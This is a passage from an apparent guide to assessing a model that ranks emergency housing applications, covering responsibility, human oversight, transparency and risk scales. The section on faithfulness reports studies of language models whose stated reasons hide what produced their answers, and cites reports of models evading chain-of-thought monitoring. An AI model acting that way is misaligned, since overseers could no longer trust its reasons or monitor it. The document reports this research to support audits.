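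The city could add a second route in which a caseworker reads the file and places it in the list by hand. She should not see the model's rank, since she might simply follow it. The route is a real alternative only if choosing it neither delays the applicant's case nor lowers their rank.

Delay is the easier problem to solve. The model can rank a file within minutes of its arrival, while a handwritten "please read manually" note could sit in a tray for days. If one applicant in twenty refused, the office would have about two such files per working day, which a caseworker could read first thing in the morning. Reading a file first doesn't give it a high rank, so refusing wouldn't give anyone priority.

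The office can test before launch whether refusing the model affects an applicant's rank. A caseworker ranks a sample of files by hand without seeing the model's ranks, and the office compares the two rankings, especially for households that experienced staff agree are urgent. If those households regularly rank lower by hand, refusing would put them at a disadvantage. If they rank higher by hand, applicants confident enough to refuse would get better service than those who don't, and the city would have to improve the model's ranking for everyone before offering a choice.

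The file should not show later readers that the applicant refused, because they might suspect she has something to hide. The form should also offer the choice in plain words, next to the question about where the household will sleep tonight, with neither answer ticked in advance.

Even a fair second route protects applicants only partly. The woman who refused the model keeps it from misreading her own account, but if it misreads her neighbours' accounts and wrongly moves ten less urgent households up, she still waits behind them. If the city can't staff the second route, it should leave the consent box off the form and tell applicants plainly that a model will help to rank them.

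## Judging effects on responsibility

Suppose the model ranks a family near the bottom of the day's list, a caseworker confirms the rank, and the family spends Friday night in a car because nobody opened their file in time. The question of who was responsible has at least four possible meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in 1968 with a sea captain. The captain is responsible for his ship because that is his job, and he may be responsible for losing it because he was drunk. A storm can also be "responsible" for a shipwreck.

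| Kind of responsibility | Question | The family in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | What contributed to the harm? | The vendor's training data, the model's rank, the caseworker's click |
| Role | Whose job was it to prevent the harm? | The caseworker's, and that of the manager who plans her day |
| Moral | Who deserves blame? | Anyone who knew, or should have known, and could have acted differently |
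| Legal | Who must pay compensation or face a penalty? | Probably the city, if anyone |

A caseworker who confirms a bad rank helps cause the harm, but she deserves no blame if the screen hid the sentence that mattered. An application damages responsibility when it allows harms that no one had both the job and a fair chance to prevent. No one can then answer to the family for what happened on Friday night, and no one has much reason to prevent it from happening again.

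### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that machines that learn make such cases unavoidable. His argument has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for a result only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The operating manual passes it from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
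3. The programmer of a learning machine doesn't write its behaviour and can't read it off from a neural network. If the machine goes on learning in use, making errors is part of how it learns.
4. The operator can't predict the behaviour either. Often she can't supervise it, because the machine is too fast, has more information than she does, or would cost too much to watch.
5. For some harms, therefore, nobody had enough control, and it would be unjust to blame anyone.

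One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. He doubts that society will give up such machines, so he wants morality and law to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

The housing tool fits the argument only partly. If the vendor freezes the model before delivery, then unlike the lift, it doesn't learn in use, and the city can test the exact version it will run. But nobody can tell from the model's internal numbers how it will rank an unusual file. The fourth step is the weakest here. Matthias considers having an expert verify every result, but dismisses the idea because his example, a cancer-detection system, was meant for places without experts. The housing office has experts, and although they are short of time, somebody decided how much time they get.

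Some critics reply that the gap is nothing new. Employers are liable for their employees' carelessness, and a dog owner answers for a bite he didn't foresee, because he knew that dogs bite and chose to keep one. Matthias grants that the lift's manufacturer may be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but he denies that statistics about lifts in general settle who is responsible for a particular failure. The critics seem to have the stronger argument for the city's purposes. If tests show that the model misranks one urgent household in a hundred, and the city launches it without any safeguard, the city is responsible for exposing those 20 households a year to the risk, even though it couldn't have named them in advance.

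Others reply that the gap appears only because people look for a single culprit. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the term "problem of many hands" for cases where so many officials contribute to a decision that no one seems to have made it. The vendor, the buyer, the manager and the caseworker might each deserve part of the blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that assigning responsibility gets harder as systems get more complex. If blame is spread, everyone may also conclude that their own share is negligible. But sharing blame doesn't have to reduce each person's blame, just as two burglars who steal a piano together are each guilty of the whole theft.

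### Closing the gap by design

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers can prevent the gap. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many states agreed that people should keep control over lethal force but lacked a detailed account of what that meant. The paper proposes two necessary conditions for such control.

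The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If the facts were different in a way that mattered, the system would behave differently. One example of a failure is a program that distinguished photos of wolves from photos of huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training photos stood in snow. Its answers were right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A housing model might similarly rank long, well-written accounts as urgent because advice workers had helped to write the urgent ones in its training data. The office can check for this by rewriting some files in clumsier German without changing the facts, which should leave the ranks the same.

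The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. It isn't enough for one person to meet the first requirement and another to meet the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could easily happen with the housing tool. The vendor's engineers might know that the model handles very short applications badly but assume that the caseworker will notice, while the caseworker knows that confirming ranks is her job but assumes that the model is accurate.

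Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he is to blame because he chose to drink before driving. By the same reasoning, a manager who gives caseworkers too little time to read may be to blame for mistakes the caseworkers could no longer prevent.

The two conditions don't guarantee a good result. A commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack can still have meaningful control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want someone to be able to act against harm, but their definition of tracing includes only understanding. The housing office therefore has to check separately whether the person who understands the problem has the power to act on it.

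An organisation that names a responsible person without giving her control creates what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots, although the autopilot had disconnected and left them to handle a confusing situation with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude. In the housing office, the log records the caseworker's name next to every rank but not who decided how many ranks she has to confirm.

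### What the law requires of human oversight

Human oversight is the usual remedy, and it is among the AI Act's high-risk duties that now start in December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the details. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

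- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it malfunctions
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all
- stop the system safely

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the people the deployer gives the task to need support as well as competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two people must normally verify each match separately, but no such rule applies to a housing list.

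Neither article sets a minimum time per case or requires anyone to show that the overseers catch mistakes. The provision on automation bias is particularly weak, because being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily remove it, and the provider doesn't control the caseload. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. TechDispatch (2025), a publication of the EU's data protection supervisor, lists several wrong assumptions about oversight, including that operators have the authority to decide and that they have suitable means of overriding the system.

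### Does oversight work?

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest experiments on this question, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a small loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

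One group of 460 decided alone. Another 474 got recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 got them from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals didn't follow either model much. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. Yet the discriminatory model changed whom they chose. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, while those who used this model discriminated against women and Italians. A weak influence can matter a lot if it always pushes in the same direction. The fair model removed the bias against men but not the bias over nationality.

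Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias, and that professionals overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. Interviewed participants (13 in total) put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and showing decision-makers data on their own performance and biases.

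In other experiments people deferred to AI much more. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), the published paper by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, reports that the 528 participants chose candidates from each racial group at equal rates when they worked alone or with an unbiased AI. With a biased AI, they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time.

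Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's mistakes. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

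These results are easier to reconcile if deference depends on whether people have their own grounds for disagreeing. The Washington participants had none, because the candidates were equally good. The Italian and German professionals believed they could judge people better than a model could. None of the experiments took place in a benefits office, but a caseworker who has time to read only the model's reasons is probably more like the Washington participants. Giving her more time won't help if she shares the model's biases. In a 2023 experiment by Friso Selten and colleagues, Dutch police officers trusted recommendations more when they confirmed the officers' own judgement.

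### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a warning against blaming such failures on AI being hard to understand. The scheme used simple automation, with no machine learning, and anyone could have checked its central calculation on paper. Nobody involved can therefore use Matthias's argument as an excuse.

People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. The robodebt scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and treated any mismatch with her reports as a sign of overpayment. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The calculation would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had truthfully reported no income. She would have to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from years before. According to the Mortgage Business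 article *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people.

Many people knew something was wrong. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that this use of averaging was probably unlawful without new legislation. Wilkie (2023), in *Royal commission blows lid on Robodebt*, recalls that as a member of parliament he warned the Ombudsman and ministers as early as 2016. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her department's leadership in 2017 that it was raising false debts. Members of the appeals tribunal began overturning debts the same year, but the department neither challenged those rulings in court nor changed the scheme, so each ruling helped only the person who had appealed.

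Taylor understood the problem but had no authority to end the scheme. More senior people had that authority, but they failed to ask the obvious questions or to act on the answers. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, took the proposal to cabinet. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found that he had allowed cabinet to be misled about the need for new legislation, a finding he rejects. The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department running the scheme, fell short in her obligations, as the Goulburn Post reports.

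JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports that the Commission heard 115 witnesses over 46 days. The Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage Prime Minister Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The broadcaster SBS reports that the Commission found the government should have scrapped or drastically changed the scheme in 2017, when its "probable illegality" became clear. The scheme ended about two years later.

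Blaming individuals took a long time. A sealed chapter of the report recommended referring people for civil and criminal prosecution, and The New Daily (2023) lists the federal police and the anti-corruption commission among the bodies that received parts of the report. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct, but it couldn't penalise those who had already left. The victims eventually got a remedy, which The Conversation credits to community activism, journalism, political scrutiny and legal aid together. The list is damning because it doesn't include the department's own complaints procedure.

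### A caseworker with three minutes

The housing office can check for the same weaknesses before launch. In the city's current design, a caseworker has three minutes to confirm each rank.

The log already links every rank to a named person, but the office needs to name more people than that. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart doesn't show who set the three-minute limit, who can switch the model off, or who has to call the vendor when the same mistake appears twice. The city should name someone for each of these tasks, as well as the person who signs off on the remaining risk.

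Next, the office should check whether the caseworker has the power and the time to overrule the model. If confirming a rank takes one click and changing it requires a written justification, the software discourages her from disagreeing. Most adults read about 240 words a minute, so in three minutes she can read about 700 words if she does nothing else. That is too little for an application with a long form and a letter from a landlord. The caseworker will have to skip something, and the model's reasons are the quickest part to read.

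At three minutes each, the day's 40 applications take two hours. Spending ten minutes on each would be a full-time job. If the city can't afford that, the caseworker could use her two hours to read 12 files properly. She could take most of them from the bottom of the list, where a mistake harms a family most, and choose the rest at random. The office would have to admit that the model alone had ranked the other 28, which may bring them under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Hurriedly confirming all 40 might not avoid those rules either. TechDispatch also says it is wrong to assume that a decision isn't automated as long as a human supervises the system.

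The rate at which the caseworker overrules the model is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Suppose she changes 1% of ranks, or 100 a year. Either the model is excellent or she rarely checks its ranks. The office can find out by extending its regular rereading of low-ranked files to a random sample of the whole list. If 8% of the sample has serious mistakes, about 800 ranks a year need changing, and the caseworker catches at most an eighth of them. Planting known errors in the list is a more direct test. A high rate isn't necessarily good either, because she may be overruling the model to suit her own preferences, as some of the professionals in Gaudeul's experiment did. The office should therefore check which applicants she moves up and down. It shouldn't set a target for the rate, because she could meet it with trivial changes, such as swapping the applicants ranked 20 and 21.

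The last check is on redress. The office already needs to correct a wrong rank before the household's deadline, but Robodebt shows that correcting one case at a time isn't enough. When an applicant proves that her rank was wrong, a named person should search for other files with the same mistake and have the power to suspend the ranking until the search is finished. If the mistake has cost a family money, the city should compensate them first and settle with the vendor afterwards, so that the family doesn't have to work out whose software was at fault.

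On this evidence, the caseworker doesn't deserve the blame for that family's night in the car, unless she ignored something she had time to see. Much of the blame belongs to whoever set the three-minute limit, if they knew or should have known what a file contains. Until she has time to read the files, the city shouldn't count her confirmation as a safeguard.

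## Judging transparency

An applicant often knows facts that a hurried caseworker misses, such as the date her host wants her to leave. But she can correct the office's mistakes only if she finds out what its staff believe about her. To judge transparency, an assessor therefore has to ask who the application gives information to, what that information covers, and what they can use it for.

Orwat and colleagues point out that a "black box" system may be incomprehensible to its own developers, or only to outsiders such as affected persons and oversight bodies. Some opacity comes from the model itself, which relates many variables in complex ways, and some comes from trade secrecy. Opacity also depends on how much effort people put into understanding the system, since they can test software and study its results.

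In the housing office, four audiences need to know about four things.

| | That AI is used | How it works in general | Why this result | How it was built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker (user) | Which words on the screen the model wrote | Which kinds of file it tends to misrank | Which facts affected the rank | Rarely needed |
| Applicant (affected person) | That a model ranked her file, and what the caseworker did | What counts as urgent | What the office believes about her, and what would have changed the result | Rarely needed |
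| Outside expert | Where in the process the model runs | Error rates for different groups | A way to rerun the case with altered facts | Training data, settings and version |
| Auditor | A dated record of every use | Test reports that she can check | Logs of the input, the rank and any change | Records of who approved what |

The Fraunhofer catalogue (Poretschkin et al.) also divides transparency by audience, but it puts users and affected persons in the same risk area. That grouping fits poorly here, because the caseworker can open the file while the applicant has only a letter. A vendor can provide excellent documentation for experts without helping the caseworker or the applicant.

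### A value or a means?

In 2009 the philosophers Matteo Turilli and Luciano Floridi argued that transparency isn't an ethical principle in itself. It can help or hinder other things people value, depending on what someone discloses. For example, publishing every applicant's file would make the housing office very transparent but seriously violate applicants' privacy. A manual for businesses from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) also treats explanation largely as a means to other ends. It calls the right to an explanation central because people often need one before they can claim compensation or go to court.

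Kafka's novel *The Trial* suggests that transparency matters for more than its usefulness. Josef K. never learns what he is accused of. Most readers would think that the court wronged him by not telling him, even if no defence could have saved him. Waldron's account of dignity can explain why, since a person of equal standing can expect an answer whether or not she can use it.

An assessor can use both views of transparency without settling which is right. To judge transparency as a means, she can check whether an explanation lets people do something they couldn't do before reading it. On the dignity view, the office also owes reasons to everyone it turns down, including people with nothing left to contest.

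### The legal minimum

Article 13 of the AI Act covers what the provider must tell the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions for use must include the system's tested accuracy, the circumstances that may affect it and foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. Some of the most useful items are conditional. For instance, the provider must report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", so the city should demand those figures in its contract. Like the other high-risk duties, Article 13 doesn't apply yet, and it doesn't require anyone to pass the information on to applicants.

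Article 50, however, has applied since 2 August 2026. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the amended text, which requires providers to ensure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* limits the duty to systems designed for a genuine two-way exchange and excludes those that work only in the background. The housing tool processes a form and gives a caseworker a list, so Article 50 probably doesn't entitle the applicant to know that the tool exists. The separate duty to tell people about high-risk systems would cover her, but the 2026 amendments postponed it.

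If the city added a chatbot to help people fill in the form, Article 50 would apply to the chatbot. In June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RealityTest, a benchmark for checking whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask. It covers five languages, in text and speech.

Article 86 fits the applicant's situation best. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives her a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Three conditions apply:

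- The deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way.
- She considers that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so she keeps the right even if a caseworker confirmed the rank.

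It is less clear when she can use this right. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* lists the rules that classify systems as high-risk among the postponed parts, but not Article 86. The right has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but there may be no legally high-risk systems it covers until December 2027. If the tool is already in use by then, the city could argue that it has until August 2030 to comply.

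Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An essay from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that its practical impact may be limited because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right. This seems right for fully automated decisions. But where a person makes the final decision, Article 86 may be the applicant's only right to an explanation under EU law.

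The GDPR's right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In the leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), a mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract of €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her credit inadequate. The assessment company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

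The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't easily understand them. The complexity of the processing didn't remove the duty to explain it. The Court suggested that, for profiling of this kind, it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. It considered that the right to an explanation exists mainly so that people can express their view of an automated decision and contest it.

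It would be risky for the city to argue that the ruling doesn't apply because its caseworkers make the decisions. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A caseworker who confirms ranks without reading the files is arguably drawing strongly on those ranks.

### Four kinds of explanation

The law doesn't prescribe a technique. The usual ones differ in what they can prove.

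| Kind | What it gives the reader | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A share of the result for each input | Roughly how much the output depended on each input, compared with a chosen baseline | That the input should count, or what would change the result |
| Counterfactual | A change that would have led to a different result | That this change is enough, if someone has rerun the model with it | That it is the only such change, or the most important one |
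| Example | Similar cases and their results | Whether the office treats cases that look alike in the same way | That those cases influenced this result |
| The model's written reasons | A readable argument | That the model produced this text | That the argument produced the result |

Many feature attributions use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members. Suppose the housing tool calculates an urgency score. Compared with a file that contains neither fact, an eviction date alone adds 20 points, a small child alone adds 10, and the two together add 50. The date adds 20 points if it is counted first and 40 if it is counted after the child, so its Shapley value is the average, 30. The child's value is the average of 10 and 30, which is 20. The two values add up to 50, but they don't show that 20 of those points appear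 only when the date and the child occur together.

A dishonest provider can also manipulate attributions. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race when predicting reoffending, yet two popular attribution methods produced innocent-looking explanations for them. Those methods test a model on artificial variations of a case, and the researchers' models detected these variations and applied harmless criteria to them. An auditor should therefore examine the model's predictions for real people as well as the explanations.

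Counterfactuals are easier for an applicant to use. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed them in 2017 to explain decisions without revealing a system's internal workings. For example, an office might write, "If you had to leave by 14 June instead of 30 June, we would have treated your case as urgent." However, several changes might each have changed the result, and the office chooses which one to mention. If a different surname would also have moved the applicant up, a letter that mentioned only her moving date would be true but would hide the discrimination.

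### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Explanations often make people trust an output more without making them better at noticing when it is wrong. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

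Even an honest and simple explanation can make it harder for people to notice a model's mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 participants who estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Participants who could see exactly how the model calculated a price from a few features were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

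Language models make explanations more fluent. In a study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, people checked factual claims either with a search engine or with explanations from ChatGPT. The explanations were faster to use and about as helpful overall, but people relied on them too much when the explanations were wrong. Giving people arguments both for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, but didn't make them significantly more accurate than people who used a search engine. Models newer than those in the study make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they still make may well be just as persuasive.

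Results are more encouraging for tasks in which the explanation makes an answer easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes to solve with an AI's help. In difficult mazes, where checking the AI's answer unaided took work, explanations that made checking easier reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, drawing on earlier research, argued the same year that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer.

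Each reason the tool drafts for the caseworker should link to the sentence in the application that it relies on. The caseworker can check "Can stay until 30 June" in seconds if the applicant's own words appear beside it. Links won't show what the model missed, so the tool should also show the strongest evidence for a higher rank. Before launch, the office can plant errors in a set of files and give half the caseworkers the drafted reasons and the other half only the ranks. If the group with reasons catches fewer errors, the office should hide the reasons until the caseworker has read the application.

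### Do a model's stated reasons match what produced the answer?

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what produced the output. An explanation can be sensible and get the facts of the case right without being faithful. For example, an official might reject an applicant because of her accent but cite a document that really is missing from her file.

Researchers test whether a model's explanation is faithful by adding something to the prompt that could sway its answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then often chose A for new questions even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave hints to models that write out their reasoning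 before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

This written reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, is still useful evidence. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended monitoring it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor it might easily be lost.

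More recent evidence supports the warning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their steps, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when told to. The technical paper behind it, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to work without written steps to the underlying model getting better at predicting text. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect, but expects written reasoning to become a weaker guide as models become more intelligent.

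These studies are about supervising AI systems, not about letters from a housing office. But ranking a short application is probably much easier than the problems that models can now solve without written steps. The housing tool can therefore rank an application without the reasons it drafts, and nobody should assume that it used them.

The office can test whether the drafted reason produced the rank without looking inside the model. It first runs the same file several times, because a language model's output can vary by chance. Then it changes only the fact that the reason mentions and runs the file again. If the rank doesn't change, either the reason didn't produce it or another fact was enough by itself, and changing both facts will help show which. The office should also change something that should be irrelevant, such as the applicant's name. If the rank changes but the reasons stay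 the same, the reasons omit something that affected the rank.

### Trade secrets, gaming and privacy

An applicant hardly ever needs the source code or the training data, so explanations threaten trade secrets less than vendors suggest. When an explanation would expose a trade secret, the CJEU requires the company to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access if it would compromise a trade secret.

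That solution is fair but slow. An Austrian court ruled in the phone customer's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still trying to have the decision enforced. A family with nowhere to sleep can't wait that long. The city's contract should give it the right to tell applicants which facts affected their rank and to let an independent expert rerun cases.

A better objection is that people will game the system once they know what it rewards. Whether they do depends on what the office discloses. If applicants learn that an eviction date matters and the office asks for the landlord's letter, most of them will send the letter, which is what the office needs. If they learn that the word "desperate" raises the rank, they will all write it, but then the real problem is that the model rewards a word. Secrecy wouldn't prevent this kind of gaming, because advisers who handle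 many applications would soon notice the pattern, and only their clients would benefit. Some secrecy is still justified, for instance about which documents the office checks for forgery.

Privacy limits what the office can explain to an applicant. She can't fully understand her place in a queue without knowing about the people ahead of her, but in a small town, "a woman with two children who is fleeing her husband" may be enough to identify someone. The office should compare the applicant with a published standard of urgency, and leave comparisons with other files to an auditor.

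The explanation can also endanger the applicant. If she lives with a violent partner, he could hurt her if he opens the letter and reads about the violence she reported. The form has to ask for a safe address or phone number, and the explanation should go there.

### The letter test

Suppose that the office turns an applicant down for now because of her low rank, and that she has only its letter. Can she say what to correct and where to appeal? An office might easily send something like this:

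> We use artificial intelligence to support our decisions. Having considered all the circumstances, we cannot give your application priority at present. We will contact you if this changes.

The letter discloses that AI is involved, but nobody could correct anything after reading it. A better version would be:

> We cannot offer you emergency housing this week. We understood from your form that you can stay with your sister until 30 June. If you have to leave by 14 June, your case is urgent. If our date is wrong, you can call Ms Weber on the number above and she will correct it today. A computer program suggested your place on the list, and Ms Weber confirmed it. You can appeal our decision to the city's complaints office by 4 July.

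The office may send the sentence about 14 June only if it is true. To check, someone has to rerun the file with that date and see whether the case becomes urgent. It also helps to define "urgent" by a fixed standard rather than by place in the queue, which depends on who else applied that day.

This letter would still fail a woman whose file has the right date but leaves out that her sister's boyfriend threatens her. She can see what the office recorded, but she might not realise that it missed something important. Every letter should include the same short list of what makes a case urgent, including threats or violence at home. Because everyone receives the list, it doesn't reveal what any applicant has reported.

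Before launch, the office can test the letter with former applicants, including some who read German as a second language. Each person gets an invented life story and a letter based on a file with one mistake. The mistake is a wrong fact in some files and a missing fact in others. Without help, the reader has to say what the mistake is, whom to contact about it, and where and by when to appeal. City staff shouldn't be the readers, since they already know how the office works.

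If people find the wrong dates but not the missing threats, the office should rewrite the list and repeat the test with new readers. It should also call the number in the letter on a busy Monday morning to check that Ms Weber answers.

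## Estimating how severe and how likely the harm is

The housing office now has a long list of possible harms, from contemptuous drafts to letters that nobody can act on. It can't deal with all of them at once, so it has to estimate how bad each one would be and how often it would happen. A factory can measure accidents in lost working days, but there is no such unit for waiting too long for a bed or being ignored by a public office. Assessors therefore use ordinal scales, which put harms in order without measuring the distance between them. A four-star hotel, for example, should be better than a two-star one, but nobody can say that it is twice as good.

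### The Catalan model

Catalonia's data protection authority (APDCAT) presented a set of such scales to the Catalan parliament on 28 January 2025, according to DigiMed's *FRIA model* (2025). APDCAT entered its model for a prize, and its *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) lists the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities among those that have adopted the model.

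*Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, by Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025), describes the method, which builds on a template Mantelero proposed a year earlier. The assessor begins with a questionnaire about the system, the rights it may affect, the controls already in place and the people who should have a say. The assessor then grades the risk to each right, chooses measures to reduce it and grades the risk again.

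In the model, likelihood combines the *probability* of a harmful outcome with *exposure*, the number of people the harm could reach among those identified as potentially affected. Severity combines the *gravity* of the harm with the *effort* needed to overcome it and undo its effects.

| Grade | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Unlikely or very unlikely | Few or very few of those identified | Minor | No real difficulty, e.g. lost time or irritation |
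| Medium | May happen | Some | Significant | Some difficulty, e.g. extra costs, fear or stress |
| High | Likely | Most | Serious | Serious difficulty, e.g. financial loss or worse health |
| Very high | Very likely | Almost all | Serious or even irreversible | Nobody can undo it, e.g. lasting illness or death |

The assessor combines the grades using three four-by-four matrices. The first turns probability and exposure into a grade for likelihood, the second turns gravity and effort into a grade for severity, and the third turns likelihood and severity into an overall grade for the right. In each matrix, she looks up the cell where the two grades meet, so she does no arithmetic. For instance, high probability and low exposure give medium likelihood. Mantelero and colleagues chose four grades partly so that assessors, who tend to drift towards the middle of a scale, would have no middle grade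 to choose.

Mantelero and colleagues grade the impact on each right separately and give the system no overall grade. They would not combine a small impact on data protection and a large one on freedom of expression into a medium total, because protecting one right well doesn't compensate anyone for the loss of another. They consider competing interests only after the grading, because such interests may justify an impact but don't make it smaller.

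The weakest part of the model is the scale for gravity, which defines a harm of high gravity as one that is "serious". Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, criticise many assessment models for relying on vague or circular terms such as "gravity", "intensity" and "magnitude". They propose more concrete parameters, which cover objective effects, the perceptions of the people concerned, and effects on individuals, groups and society. The Catalan scale for effort is already more concrete, since an assessor can find out whether a delay has cost a family money or made a child ill.

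### A real case: predicting who will drop out of university

Mantelero and colleagues tested the model on real projects and published four of the cases. Three were a tool that helps a company fill vacancies from its own staff, a system for cancer treatment based on medical images, and a voice assistant for older people. The fourth was a planned platform for Spanish universities that would predict which students were likely to drop out, so tutors could help them early. It would use school records, enrolment forms, marks and personal circumstances, such as whether a student had a job.

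The team considered all the rights in the EU Charter and found four at risk. The table shows the team's grades before and after the planned measures.

| Right | Likelihood | Severity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Medium → medium | Medium → low | Medium → low |
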